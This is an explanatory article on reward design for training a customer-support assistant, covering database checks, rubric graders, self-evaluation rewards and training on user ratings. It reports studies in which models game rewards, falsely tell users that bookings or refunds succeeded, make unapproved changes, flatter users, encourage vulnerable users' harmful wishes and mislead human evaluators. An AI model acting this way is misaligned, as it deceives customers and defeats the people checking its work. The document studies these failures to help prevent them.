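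A business rule can cover thousands of requests. The billing company could reject any reply that promises a refund on a purchase more than 14 days old. The program would need to extract the promise from the reply and get the purchase date from the account, but nobody would have to label individual requests. However, a reply that promises no refund always satisfies this rule, so an assistant trained on it alone could earn the full reward by refusing every refund. The developers would need a second rule requiring the assistant to offer a refund to every eligible customer who asks.

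If the assistant can change records, a program can check its work by querying the database afterwards. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* gives the example of a traveller who asks for a quiet hotel room. The agent says it has added the request, but the booking's field for special requests is still empty. Someone reading only the conversation would probably count this as a success.

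### Database checks as a training reward

ThinkingBox is a test environment that catches such failures by giving the agent a simulated business to work in. Every attempt starts from a fresh copy of the same synthetic records. The agent talks to a simulated user, a language model that reveals details such as the booking reference only when asked, and it can change the records only through the tools provided. When the conversation ends, the system collects the changed records and runs the task's checks. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, define the verdict on an attempt $\rho$ at a task $x$ as

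$$V(x,\rho)=\prod_{i=1}^{m}c_i(s_T,e,\rho)$$

Here $s_T$ is the final state, $e$ is the set of changes the agent made, and each of the $m$ checks $c_i$ returns 1 or 0. A single failed check makes the product 0. The agent may use its tools in any order, but the attempt fails if the agent omits a required change or makes an extra one, such as a duplicate ticket.

The researchers used this verdict as the reward for 50 steps of GRPO on Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model. They chose the 187 training tasks by running the untrained model several times on candidate tasks and keeping those it sometimes passed and sometimes failed, according to PyTorchKR's *ThinkingBox-Training 공개* (2026), a Korean developer forum's summary of Microsoft's October post on the training. With GRPO, the model would have learned little from tasks it always passed or always failed. They then tested the model on 507 other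 tasks, with 20 attempts at each.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 51.70% | 60.78% |
| Tasks passed in all 20 attempts | 38 | 107 |
| Tasks passed at least once | 453 | 446 |

Training mostly made the model more consistent on tasks it could already do some of the time. Microsoft's team describes this as sharpening, the same effect as majority voting, except that the reward favours attempts that pass the checks rather than the most common ones. *ThinkingBox* (Kundu and Milletari, 2026) describes a traveller who asks for a change to a $1,450 hotel booking that company policy allows only with a manager's approval. Before training, the model made the change without approval in 15 of 20 attempts and told the traveller it was done. After training, it left the booking and payments alone in all 20, though PyTorchKR reports that some other record was still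 wrong in one of those attempts.

It is less clear how far the improvement extends beyond the training tasks. Microsoft's post calls the benchmark out-of-distribution, meaning that it differs in kind from the training data. But the project's code repository describes the test tasks as new tasks from the same workflow domains and explicitly doesn't claim that they are out-of-distribution. The training tasks aren't public, so outsiders can't check which description is right. The success rate rose in all five of the benchmark's business domains, with gains ranging from about 4 points in retail to almost 15 in a bank's internal IT support.

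Another limitation of the reward is that, on 477 of the 507 tasks, the verdict does not depend on what the agent tells the user. An agent can issue the correct refund, tell the customer that it refused one, and still pass. Li and colleagues accepted this limitation to keep the verdicts deterministic. On the other 30 tasks, a language model also answers a yes-or-no question about the final reply, such as whether it says that a quiet room is subject to availability.

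Hiding the checks from the model and reporting infrastructure failures separately from failed attempts both matter more in training than in testing. The training version of ThinkingBox does both, according to Hugging Face's *OpenEnv documentation*. If a server crash counted as a failed attempt, GRPO would train the model to avoid whatever it was doing at the time.

A company can't just replay its production log in such an environment. The log contains the customer's request but usually not the state of every relevant record at the time, and the company wouldn't let a partly trained model issue real refunds. Li and colleagues rebuilt confidential support cases as tasks with invented customers and records. The billing company would have to do similar work for each kind of request it wanted to cover.

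### Expected answers under another name

ThinkingBox needs expected answers, in the form of database states. Each task has one "golden" end state, which reviewers inspected by hand, and a program compares the final database with it. The researchers excluded cases where several outcomes were defensible. Unlike an expected written reply, an expected end state allows any wording and any sequence of tool calls, but someone who knows the policy still has to decide the correct outcome of every task.

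Test suites vary in how much of the answer they specify. NVIDIA's *Two-Stage SWE RL for Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking*, a training recipe for software engineering, uses two kinds of reward. In the first stage, a program compares the arguments of the model's tool call with those of a reference action, which is an ordinary expected answer. In the second, the model tries to fix a real software problem and is rewarded if its code passes the tests. Tests allow solutions that their author never thought of, but each problem needs its own tests. A test that lists an input and the required output also contains an expected answer for that input.

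With a general business rule, nobody has to label each request. The two refund rules together determine the right decision for every customer who asks, so they can serve as a program that generates expected answers when needed. An expert still has to write the rules and update them when the refund policy changes. Otherwise, training will reward decisions that follow the old policy on every relevant request.

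A model can be rewarded for a correct result even when it used the wrong method. In text-to-SQL, a model translates a question into a database query, and the usual check compares the query's result with that of a reference query. Suppose a manager asks how many customers made late payments in March, and the model's query counts late payments instead. If no customer paid late twice that month, both queries return the same number. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) identify this flaw in the standard reward in *Putting Task Expertise into RL*. They changed the reward and, although a program computed it, also relied on experts to verify the training set. The resulting model surpassed human accuracy on the task.

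### A model that checks its own arithmetic

A program or a language model can perform the same check. He et al. tested the language model option by training two small base models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base, on 4,000 Countdown puzzles. Each model proposed an expression, then was prompted to verify whether the expression reached the target, and its own verdict became the reward. For comparison, they also trained the models with an entropy reward and with a reward from a program that evaluated the expressions correctly.

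Both models solved more of the 1,000 validation puzzles after training on their own verdicts than after training on the entropy reward, probably because a verdict depends on the expression's value, while entropy depends only on how predictable the text is. Around step 200, the share of rewards that agreed with the true result fell as the model began to exploit its own leniency as a verifier. The share then recovered and settled above 0.5, and the true success rate kept rising throughout. He and colleagues take the recovery as a sign that the model was learning to solve the puzzles. That seems right for this run, but if agreement was only somewhat above 0.5, many rewards could still have been wrong, and the model might find a more lasting exploit in a longer run.

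The result also depended on the verification prompt. Only one of two prompts worked for the 1.7-billion-parameter base model, but an instruction-tuned version, which had already learned to follow requests, improved with both. Its accuracy started above 60 per cent, higher than the base model ever reached, and rose to more than 80 per cent. Developers using self-verification should therefore test their prompt on some labelled examples before training.

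A few lines of code can check Countdown answers perfectly, so the task doesn't need a language model as a grader. The experiment is informative because the researchers could compare the model's verdicts with the correct ones. Verification may be harder for the model on tasks where no program can check the reply than it is on simple arithmetic.

### Rubrics for whole replies

An AI grader can judge a whole reply against a rubric, a list of written criteria. Jaloza (2026), in *Continuous improvement of agents and the evolution of evaluations*, recommends rubrics that developers can reuse across tasks and that domain experts refine, because data sets of reference answers capture only some of the outputs an agent might produce. The experts then describe what makes a reply good instead of writing a reply for every request.

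A rubric for the double-charge question might have five items. The assistant replies that the second charge is a temporary authorisation and will disappear within five days.

| Criterion | What settles it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The reply explains what the second charge is | The text | Pass |
| It says when the charge should disappear | The text | Pass |
| It says what to do if the charge is still there after that | The text | Fail |
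| The second charge really is an authorisation | The customer's account | Unknown |
| The authorisation will expire within five days | The customer's account | Unknown |

A grader given only the text can check the first three items. The explanation is plausible, so the grader may well pass the last two also, giving the reply four out of five. If the second charge is a duplicate payment, the correct score is two. If the assistant had instead said honestly that it couldn't see the charge's status and would ask a colleague to check, its reply would have failed the first two items. Training on this rubric with a text-only grader would therefore teach the assistant to guess.

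Developers can turn the verdicts into a reward in several ways. In a training recipe from Thinking Machines, a company that offers a fine-tuning service, a language model judges each criterion separately, and the reward is the share of criteria that the agent meets. Meeting four out of five criteria would earn 0.8, whereas ThinkingBox multiplies the verdicts, so the reward would be 0. The share is more useful early in training, when few replies meet every criterion and multiplying would give all the replies in most groups the same reward. But it lets a reply make up for a false statement by meeting easier criteria. A developer can prevent this by giving no reward to a reply that fails a crucial criterion.

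The information available to the grader matters at least as much as how its verdicts are combined. Like a step scorer, it may rely on an outdated refund policy, and it has no information about this customer's payments unless the developers supply it. The Thinking Machines recipe gives its grader the final answer and a list of the files that the agent created, changed or deleted, so the grader can check the answer against the agent's actions. The billing company could include the account record and the current policy in the grader's prompt. The grader could then judge all five items, though it could still misread a record that a program would read correctly.

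Published results with rubric rewards are encouraging, but they don't isolate the effect of the rubric. *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (2026) trained agents in a simulated company, with rewards based on expert-written rubrics, and found that the improvement transferred to other tasks. It attributes the transfer to the environment's varied and difficult tasks, expert rubrics and realistic workflows. This is an interpretation, and any one of the three could account for most of the gain.

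### Training on the probability of "yes"

A grader can also give a finer verdict than pass or fail. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (RLME), ask an evaluator model general questions such as "Is the answer correct?" and use the probability that it responds "Yes". The same question works for every problem in a data set, so nobody has to write anything for individual problems. With evaluators $j$, questions $k$ and fixed weights $v_j$ and $w_k$, the reward is

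$$r(x,y)=\sum_{j,k} v_j\,w_k\,\log p_{j,k}$$

Evaluator $j$ gives the desired response to question $k$ with probability $p_{j,k}$. The method calculates advantages as GRPO does, but without dividing by the standard deviation.

The logarithm makes the reward much better at penalising bad replies than at picking out the best one. If the evaluator gives four billing replies probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1 of being right, their advantages are 0.73, 0.61, 0.14 and −1.47. Training therefore reinforces even the third reply, which is as likely to be wrong as right by the evaluator's estimate.

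In the main experiment, Qwen3-4B-Base learned to solve grade-school mathematics problems from GSM8K while acting as its own evaluator. Its accuracy rose from about 30 to over 90 per cent, nearly matching a model trained in the same way on the true answers, and the pattern held over six runs. As with majority voting, some of this gain probably came from learning the answer format. The same is true of training on true answers, so the comparison is still good evidence that labels added little at this stage.

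The choice of evaluator made less difference than the choice of model to train. A frozen copy of the starting model worked about as well as an evaluator that changed during training. However, accuracy peaked and then declined with two other small models as evaluators.

When Rentschler and Roberts continued the self-evaluation training well past its peak, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to write formulaic reasoning that presented its answer as the only logical conclusion, or to repeat the answer many times, and the evaluator tended to answer "Yes" to such text. The training objective has no KL penalty, so in principle the best policy is to write whichever reply makes "Yes" most likely, whether or not the reply is correct. A billing assistant trained this way might learn to add that it has "carefully confirmed" every charge.

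Averaging the verdicts of four evaluators made the reward smoother but didn't prevent the collapse, because the model found phrases that most of them accepted. Stopping training early did prevent it, but the researchers chose the stopping point by accuracy on validation problems. Measuring that requires knowing the correct answers, so a developer with no labels wouldn't know when to stop.

Including a few true answers in training worked better. When Rentschler and Roberts put the correct answer in the evaluator's prompt for 10 per cent of the training problems, accuracy remained stable. With 1 per cent, or about 75 of GSM8K's roughly 7,500 training problems, it declined only slightly. They suggest that these examples anchor the evaluator's standard of correctness. Another possible reason is that the model being trained has no way to distinguish the problems with a known answer. Persuasive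 nonsense earns a very low reward on those problems, so training discourages it on every problem. It is an open question whether so few labels would be enough for billing replies, which can be wrong in many more ways than a single number.

The wording of the question also changes what the model learns. In another experiment, the researchers showed the model each problem with its true answer during training, then replaced that answer with a random one in the test. Models trained on true answers or on "Is the answer correct?" learned to justify whatever answer they saw. When the training question instead asked whether the solution led logically from the problem to an answer, the model solved more than 80 per cent of the test problems despite the misleading answer.

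The billing assistant tends to give the refund period as 30 days even when its prompt contains the 14-day policy. The experiment closest to this problem tested whether a model follows a supplied text that contradicts what it learned earlier. Rentschler and Roberts trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 1,600 reading-comprehension questions, with a reward for matching the known answer. When they added a reward for answers that the evaluator rated as supported by the text, accuracy on a separate test of such conflicts rose from 61.8 to 70.4 per cent. But average accuracy on the kinds of question used in training fell from 62.1 to 57.0 per cent. Most of that loss came from one data set, DROP, which often requires calculations with figures in the text. Accuracy on DROP fell from 50.7 to 24.2 per cent, below the model's 33.3 per cent before training. A company that adds such a reward should therefore test separately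 whether the assistant still calculates dates and amounts correctly.

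## Learning from thumbs up and thumbs down

Customers can catch some errors that an AI grader can't. If the billing assistant tells a customer that her two charges were for two separate orders, but she placed only one, she knows it is wrong and may press thumbs down. Such ratings cost the company nothing and come from the people the assistant serves. But they measure users' reactions, so a model trained to earn good ratings can become more popular without becoming more accurate.

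### What a rating records

According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, one of the most common ways to collect feedback on deployed models is marking single replies as positive or negative. A click shows that one user liked or disliked a reply at that moment, but not why. A thumbs-down on the double-charge reply could mean that the explanation was wrong or too long, or that the customer was angry about the charge itself.

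A click also doesn't provide a better answer. In conventional reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), paid annotators usually compare two replies to the same request, so developers learn which is better even if both are poor. A thumbs-down only shows that a user disliked something about one reply.

With thumbs buttons, the person who rates a reply is always the person who made the request. Lambert mentions a question, inspired by the researcher John Schulman, about whether one person should do both, since people may favour replies that agree with what they have just written. Researchers call a model's habit of telling users what they want to hear sycophancy. A company that hires annotators can separate the two roles by having them rate replies to other people's requests.

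### How approval can rise while accuracy stays the same

Suppose 20,000 of the 100,000 billing replies are wrong, a higher error rate than the 8 per cent in the earlier labelling example. Customers notice 5,000 of these errors and miss the other 15,000. Those who notice an error press thumbs down 10 per cent of the time and never press thumbs up. Everyone else presses thumbs up 1 per cent of the time and thumbs down 0.1 per cent of the time, whether the reply is right or wrong, because they can't tell the difference.

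Suppose an update makes 4,000 of the noticed errors harder to spot. Before the update, the assistant told customers with a duplicate payment that their account showed only one charge, which they could see was false. After the update, it tells them the second charge is a temporary authorisation, which sounds plausible.

| | Replies before | Up | Down | Replies after | Up | Down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
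| Right | 80,000 | 800 | 80 | 80,000 | 800 | 80 |
| Wrong, unnoticed | 15,000 | 150 | 15 | 19,000 | 190 | 19 |
| Wrong, noticed | 5,000 | 0 | 500 | 1,000 | 0 | 100 |
| Total | 100,000 | 950 | 595 | 100,000 | 990 | 199 |

Approval, the share of ratings that are thumbs up, rises from 61 to 83 per cent and complaints fall by two thirds, but accuracy is still 80 per cent. The customers are arguably worse off, because those who noticed the old error could pursue the matter. Those who believe the new explanation will wait five days for a refund that isn't coming, and few of them will go back to rate the reply after that.

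A real improvement can also leave the ratings unchanged. If the developers had instead corrected 4,000 of the unnoticed errors, accuracy would have risen to 84 per cent but approval would have stayed at 61 per cent, because customers give believable wrong answers the same ratings as right ones.

### Correcting for the people who don't respond

The 61 per cent is also a misleading measure of how customers feel. In the example, 95 per cent of them noticed nothing wrong, but the few who were dissatisfied clicked much more often. Statisticians call such data "missing not at random", because the chance that a reply gets a rating depends on the quality the ratings are supposed to measure.

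The distortion can be large. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) cites a production system whose raw ratings implied a quality of 34 per cent, while a corrected estimate gave 83 per cent. Because the higher figure is also an estimate, the comparison is better evidence of how much the correction matters than of the system's true quality.

Their method, developed at Cisco, groups conversations by topic and weights each topic by its share of all traffic instead of its share of ratings. This helps if payment disputes attract many more clicks than address changes. It doesn't by itself solve the problem within a topic. Let $q$ be the share of satisfied users, $r_+$ the chance that a satisfied user presses thumbs up and $r_-$ the chance that a dissatisfied user presses thumbs down. If nobody presses the wrong button, the billing log gives

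$$q\,r_+ = 0.0095,\qquad (1-q)\,r_- = 0.00595$$

These are two equations with three unknowns. The same log could equally come from 95 per cent satisfaction, if 1 per cent of satisfied and 12 per cent of dissatisfied customers click, or from 50 per cent satisfaction, if the rates are 1.9 and 1.2 per cent.

Morandi and Viswanathan tested several corrections on a public set of replies, using GPT-4's scores as the true quality and simulating which users would respond. The raw average was off by 25 to 43 percentage points, depending on how unequal the response rates were. Corrections that made only weak assumptions about those rates were still off by 22 to 33 points, while a version that used rough prior knowledge of them was off by 4 to 13. The researchers say that an operator can get this knowledge from the feedback channel, but the counts in a log give only the two products above, so a company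 would do better to survey some customers who didn't click.

Even a perfect correction would estimate user satisfaction rather than accuracy. For the billing assistant, it would give about 95 per cent, while the true accuracy is 80 per cent.

### Three ways to train on ratings

The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning on the 950 liked replies, which at first amounts to reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a thumbs up and 0 for anything else. Of these, 800 are right and 150 are wrong, so the training set is 84 per cent accurate, compared with 80 per cent for the whole log. If every request had the same mix of possible replies, training until the model matched this set would raise its accuracy to 84 per cent. The noticed errors would disappear, and the unnoticed ones would rise from 15 to 15.8 per cent of replies. A second round would change nothing, because the remaining errors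 get a thumbs up as often as the right answers do.

For reinforcement learning on new replies, developers can train a classifier on the logged ratings and use its predicted probability of a thumbs up as the reward. They have to decide what counts as a negative example. Counting unrated replies as negative would label more than 98,000 billing replies as bad, though most of them are correct. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) points out that a satisfied user may not react, and that some replies are more likely than others to draw a reaction. For example, users may rate a warm farewell more often than an accurate invoice date.

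If the developers use only rated replies, a perfect classifier would predict a 91 per cent chance of a thumbs up for both right replies and unnoticed errors, and no chance for noticed errors. More ratings would make these estimates more precise but would not separate the right replies from the unnoticed errors.

KTO trains directly on the liked and disliked replies, without a reward model. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, took the idea from prospect theory, the work of the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky on how people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point. Define the implied reward of a reply as the logarithm of how much more likely it has become since training began:

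$$r_\theta(x,y)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}$$

With $\sigma$ for the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, the value of a reply is

$$v(x,y)=\begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta(r_\theta(x,y)-z_0)\big) & \text{if users liked it}\\ \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta(z_0-r_\theta(x,y))\big) & \text{if users disliked it}\end{cases}$$

and the loss is the average of $\lambda_y-v(x,y)$, where $\lambda_y$ is $\lambda_D$ for liked replies and $\lambda_U$ for disliked ones. The reference point $z_0$ is the KL divergence between the trained model and the starting model. In practice, developers estimate it cheaply by pairing requests with replies to other requests in the same small batch. If training raises the probability of liked replies in a crude way that also changes everything else, $z_0$ rises too and cancels the gain. The model therefore has to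 learn what distinguishes the liked replies.

Each example influences the model with strength $\lambda_y\beta\,\sigma(1-\sigma)$, where $\sigma$ is evaluated at the example's current position. This influence is greatest when the implied reward equals the reference point, as it does for every example at the start, and fades towards zero as the reward moves far from that point in either direction. With $\beta=0.1$, a liked reply whose implied reward has fallen 50 units below the reference point has less than 3 per cent of its initial influence. Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that this makes KTO robust to mislabelled examples, though it may also ignore correct examples that are hard to learn. An isolated mistaken click may well lose its influence this way. A wrong refund window that hundreds of customers liked probably won't, since the model can easily learn to produce it and the clicks are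 consistent.

KTO handles unequal numbers of likes and dislikes through two weights, $\lambda_D$ for likes and $\lambda_U$ for dislikes. With $n_D$ liked and $n_U$ disliked replies, the researchers recommend keeping $\lambda_D n_D/(\lambda_U n_U)$ between 1 and 1.5. In one experiment, they discarded 90 per cent of the good examples and raised $\lambda_D$ to 13.33 to compensate. The resulting 7-billion-parameter Llama model still did better than one trained on the complete data by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs pairs of replies. The billing log has a ratio of 1.6 with both weights at 1, so raising $\lambda_U$ to 1.2 would bring it to 1.33. Where avoiding bad replies matters most, the researchers suggest weighting dislikes even more heavily.

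These weights balance the liked and disliked replies, but they can't account for errors that nobody gave a thumbs down. The KTO experiments don't test this problem, because the researchers turned existing comparisons between replies into good and bad examples, so every reply in the training data had a label.

### Meta's experiment with heart reactions

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a model on users' reactions to replies from Meta's chatbot. Users can attach a heart to a reply, which Meta calls a Love Reaction, and they do so for about 0.1 per cent of messages. The researchers chose hearts over thumbs partly because hearts were most strongly associated with new users still being active in their second week. Thumbs up had a weaker positive association and thumbs down a negative one. This doesn't show that earning more hearts keeps users,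 since people who already like the chatbot are probably more likely both to give hearts and to return.

Meta trained a reward model on a million examples, oversampling replies with heart reactions so that they made up 10 per cent. When given one later reply with a heart and one without, the reward model scored the one with the heart higher 85 per cent of the time. Across ten model versions that Meta hadn't directly optimised for hearts, the average predicted score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in heart reactions when users tried them.

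The researchers then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. All three gave a helpfulness reward a weight of 0.7 and a safety reward a weight of 0.3, and they differed only in the weight on predicted hearts. In training, each model wrote four candidate replies at a time and learned from the best-scoring one, with a KL penalty against drifting too far. Meta randomly assigned users to the versions in an A/B test with at least a million prompts for each version.

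| | Heart weight 0 | Heart weight 0.1 | Heart weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart reactions, relative to weight 0 | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Han and colleagues report the declines in helpfulness as 4 and 16 per cent. These percentages are hard to interpret because the helpfulness model was trained on comparisons between replies, so only differences between its scores have a clear meaning. If the scores are well calibrated and the gap is the same for every prompt, a difference of 0.07 means that annotators would prefer the version without the heart reward about 52 per cent of the time, and a difference of 0.25 means they would prefer it about 56 per cent of the time. The smaller weight therefore brought extra hearts with a fairly small loss of helpfulness.

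The model with the largest heart weight sometimes said goodbye turn after turn, even when the user had typed gibberish. It learned this from the training data, where users often gave a heart as they left and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. Both models trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

But the goodbyes probably explain little of the gain. The largest heart weight produced about 280 extra hearts per million replies and about 20,800 extra replies containing "bye". If each of those replies had twice the usual 0.1 per cent chance of a heart, they would account for only about 21 of the 280. The more important change seems to have been a more cheerful tone, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. A developer who removed only the goodbyes, the most noticeable change, would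 have left most of the effect in place.

The reward model was poor at telling factual replies from non-factual ones, so the researchers thought it useful only for tone and style. It also sometimes penalised appropriate refusals. Both faults would be serious in a billing assistant, which often has to refuse refunds and where accuracy matters more than cheerfulness.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* also overstates the statistical significance of its results. Its test treats the million prompts in each group as independent, but Meta assigned users to versions, and one user can send many prompts. Some people give hearts freely and others never do, so the real uncertainty is larger. The reported p-value for the 9.7 per cent increase is 0.034, which would rise above the usual threshold of 0.05 if the variance were about a sixth larger than assumed. The 28 per cent increase would still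 be significant if the variance were eight times as large as assumed.

The same researchers also tested whether a model can learn to compare two replies to the same request from ratings of unrelated replies. This is harder than learning from pairs, because a rating may reflect the user's request or an earlier turn more than the reply itself. They randomly kept one reply from each pair in a data set of paired comparisons and labelled it good or bad. A classifier trained on these single replies was only about 3 per cent less accurate at picking the preferred reply than a conventional reward model, and the gap became marginal above 100,000 samples. But annotators had judged every pair in the original data, so the experiment did not test the effect of users who leave no rating. At its present rate, the billing company would need about 6.5 million replies to collect 100,000 ratings.

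### How Meta later used predicted reactions

Meta used ratings more cautiously for the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the model behind these characters. The researchers trained models to predict hearts, thumbs up, thumbs down and other reactions, but found the data noisy even after extensive filtering. They based the main reward on annotators' choices between replies, and used predicted thumbs up only to help select replies for supervised fine-tuning. They say it is still an open question how to use such signals effectively in reinforcement learning.

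Even the annotators' preferences were hard to learn from. When three annotators judged the same pairs, a trained reward model agreed with a randomly chosen annotator about 59 per cent of the time, no more often than an untrained model did. On pairs where all three agreed, training raised the model's accuracy from 67 to 71 per cent. A thumbs rating comes from one person, so a company that tests its reward model against individual ratings may not be able to tell whether training improved it.

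Reward models also went out of date quickly. One trained on data up to September 2024 correctly predicted 72.5 per cent of the preferences in its latest batch, but only 57.2 per cent of those collected in October. New topics and changes in the chat model's style could both contribute. A reward model trained on last year's billing ratings may therefore be poor at predicting how customers will react to a new version of the assistant.

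The twelfth version of the model behind the characters shows how a reward can mislead. A reward model trained on user conversations scored this version above its predecessor more than 70 per cent of the time, but engagement fell when real users tried it. The new version also used far more emojis. Nie and colleagues have since treated a predicted win rate above 65 per cent as a warning of overfitting, and engagement resumed its upward trend over the next three versions. This rule worked for a product whose goal was engagement, which Meta could measure directly in A/B tests, but a billing company has no comparable live measure of accuracy.

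### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's withdrawn update to GPT-4o is the best-known case of ratings contributing to a bad release. The company finished rolling it out on 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI had changed the system prompt by Sunday 27 April, and it began restoring the previous version on Monday.

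OpenAI believes that the added thumbs reward and the other changes in the update together weakened the influence of its primary reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. An extra reward can do this even if the original reward is unchanged. Suppose the primary reward gives an honest reply 1.0 and a flattering one 0.7, while the predicted thumbs reward gives them 0.2 and 0.9. If the developers add the thumbs reward with a weight of 0.3, the honest reply still scores higher, at 1.06 to 0.97. With a weight of 0.5, the flattering reply scores higher, at 1.15 to 1.10.

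OpenAI cautions that the thumbs reward acted together with other changes in the update, including improvements to the model's memory of users and its use of fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. The company calls its explanation an early assessment and doesn't separate the effects of the changes. The episode is good evidence that a thumbs reward can contribute to sycophancy in a real product, but not of how much it contributes.

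The sycophancy also got through OpenAI's testing. Automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt that its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy. It trusted the users' response over the testers' concerns and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI didn't give up on ratings afterwards. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. In its fuller account, it still described the thumbs signal as often useful, but promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to block a launch over behavior problems even if the A/B tests look good. Long-term satisfaction may be hard to use as a reward, though. Han and colleagues found that long-term signals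 such as retention could be much harder to predict from a model's replies than hearts were.

### Whether people really prefer flattery

Evidence that users reward flattery also comes from outside OpenAI. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Participants rated sycophantic replies as better, trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again. Talking to it also made them less inclined towards prosocial behavior, an effect that a company watching its ratings would have missed.

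*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) argues that sycophancy comes from the preferences themselves, not from a failure to model them accurately. If so, collecting more ratings or predicting them better won't remove the problem. The paper's analysis of how to reduce sycophancy is theoretical, and it leaves open whether developers can reduce it without losing the benefits of training on preferences.

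Ratings may also amplify sycophancy that a model had before it was trained on them. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites earlier evidence of sycophancy in models that had only their initial training on text, although another researcher couldn't reproduce this with OpenAI's base models. It also cites an analysis of Anthropic's preference data in which agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which reply people chose. A company that drops ratings from training should therefore still test for sycophancy.

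### Training on users who are easy to manipulate

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that a model can learn much worse behavior than flattery. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with repeated rounds of KTO on thumbs ratings from users simulated by language models. The model had already undergone safety training and at first behaved almost entirely acceptably.

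One of their scenarios closely resembles customer support. The user asks the assistant to book a ticket, but the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. When the assistant admitted the error, the simulated user tended to give a thumbs down. Over several rounds, the assistant learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, to ask for more details as if nothing had happened, or to suggest that the trip might be a bad idea. The billing assistant would have the same incentive to hide a failed refund.

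In another scenario, users told a therapy chatbot about a harmful desire, such as taking drugs. When only 2 per cent of users gave positive ratings to encouragement, the model learned to encourage those users and to advise the others properly. The small percentage offered little protection because the model gets the most approval by giving each kind of user what that user rewards, as long as the conversation reveals which kind it is talking to. The simulated profiles hinted that the vulnerable users were gullible, but the researchers found the same effect with other cues.

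Two attempts to prevent this had mixed results. Adding conventional safety data, up to 75 per cent of the training set, reduced the harmful behavior only slightly, though it improved scores on safety benchmarks. The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini remove conversations it judged harmful. In the booking scenario, the model then stopped lying about successful bookings but learned to talk users out of booking instead. Standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change after training on ratings, and no difference at all when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable.

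No real people took part, and the researchers acknowledge that their simulated ratings aren't representative in every setting. The models are small and old by the standards of late 2026, although the effect also appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. The booking scenario is the most convincing because it doesn't depend on gullible users. Anyone who can't see the tool's error message might thank the assistant for a booking that doesn't exist. This scenario also has the clearest remedy, which is a program that compares the assistant's claim with the tool's result and gives the reply no reward if they disagree, however much the customer liked it.

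### Whether training made human raters worse

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs, then paid human evaluators to judge whether the outputs were correct. The evaluators had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program. They approved more outputs after RLHF, although the outputs were hardly more accurate.

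| Task and reward | Wrong outputs approved before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, reward model for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained models made up more convincing evidence for wrong answers. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed the few tests the evaluators wrote. The evaluators spent about as much time on each output as before, so they hadn't simply become careless.

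Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later re-examined this work and cast doubt on part of it. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, they found that the original code had cut the stories so short that about 86 to 88 per cent of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The reward model was never given the stories, so it could reward only answers that sounded right. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories and switched to a newer model, RLHF raised accuracy from 49 to 72 per cent, and they saw no reward hacking.

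They repeated only the experiment with the general reward model, without the human evaluations. For the programming task, they found that the code had truncated about a third of the problems, but they didn't run a corrected version. The original figures are therefore weak evidence about well-designed RLHF with informed annotators. They may be better evidence about thumbs ratings, because a customer rating the double-charge reply can't see the payment system, much as the reward model wasn't given the story. Carroll, who also worked on the manipulation experiments, and his co-authors accept that optimising for user feedback creates an incentive to mislead and that this has happened in production.

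### What ratings are good for

These problems are reasons not to use ratings as a measure of correctness or as the main reward, but they matter much less when someone reads the disliked replies to find errors. OpenAI says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. In the worked example, 515 of the 595 disliked replies (87 per cent) contain an error, compared with 20 per cent of all replies.

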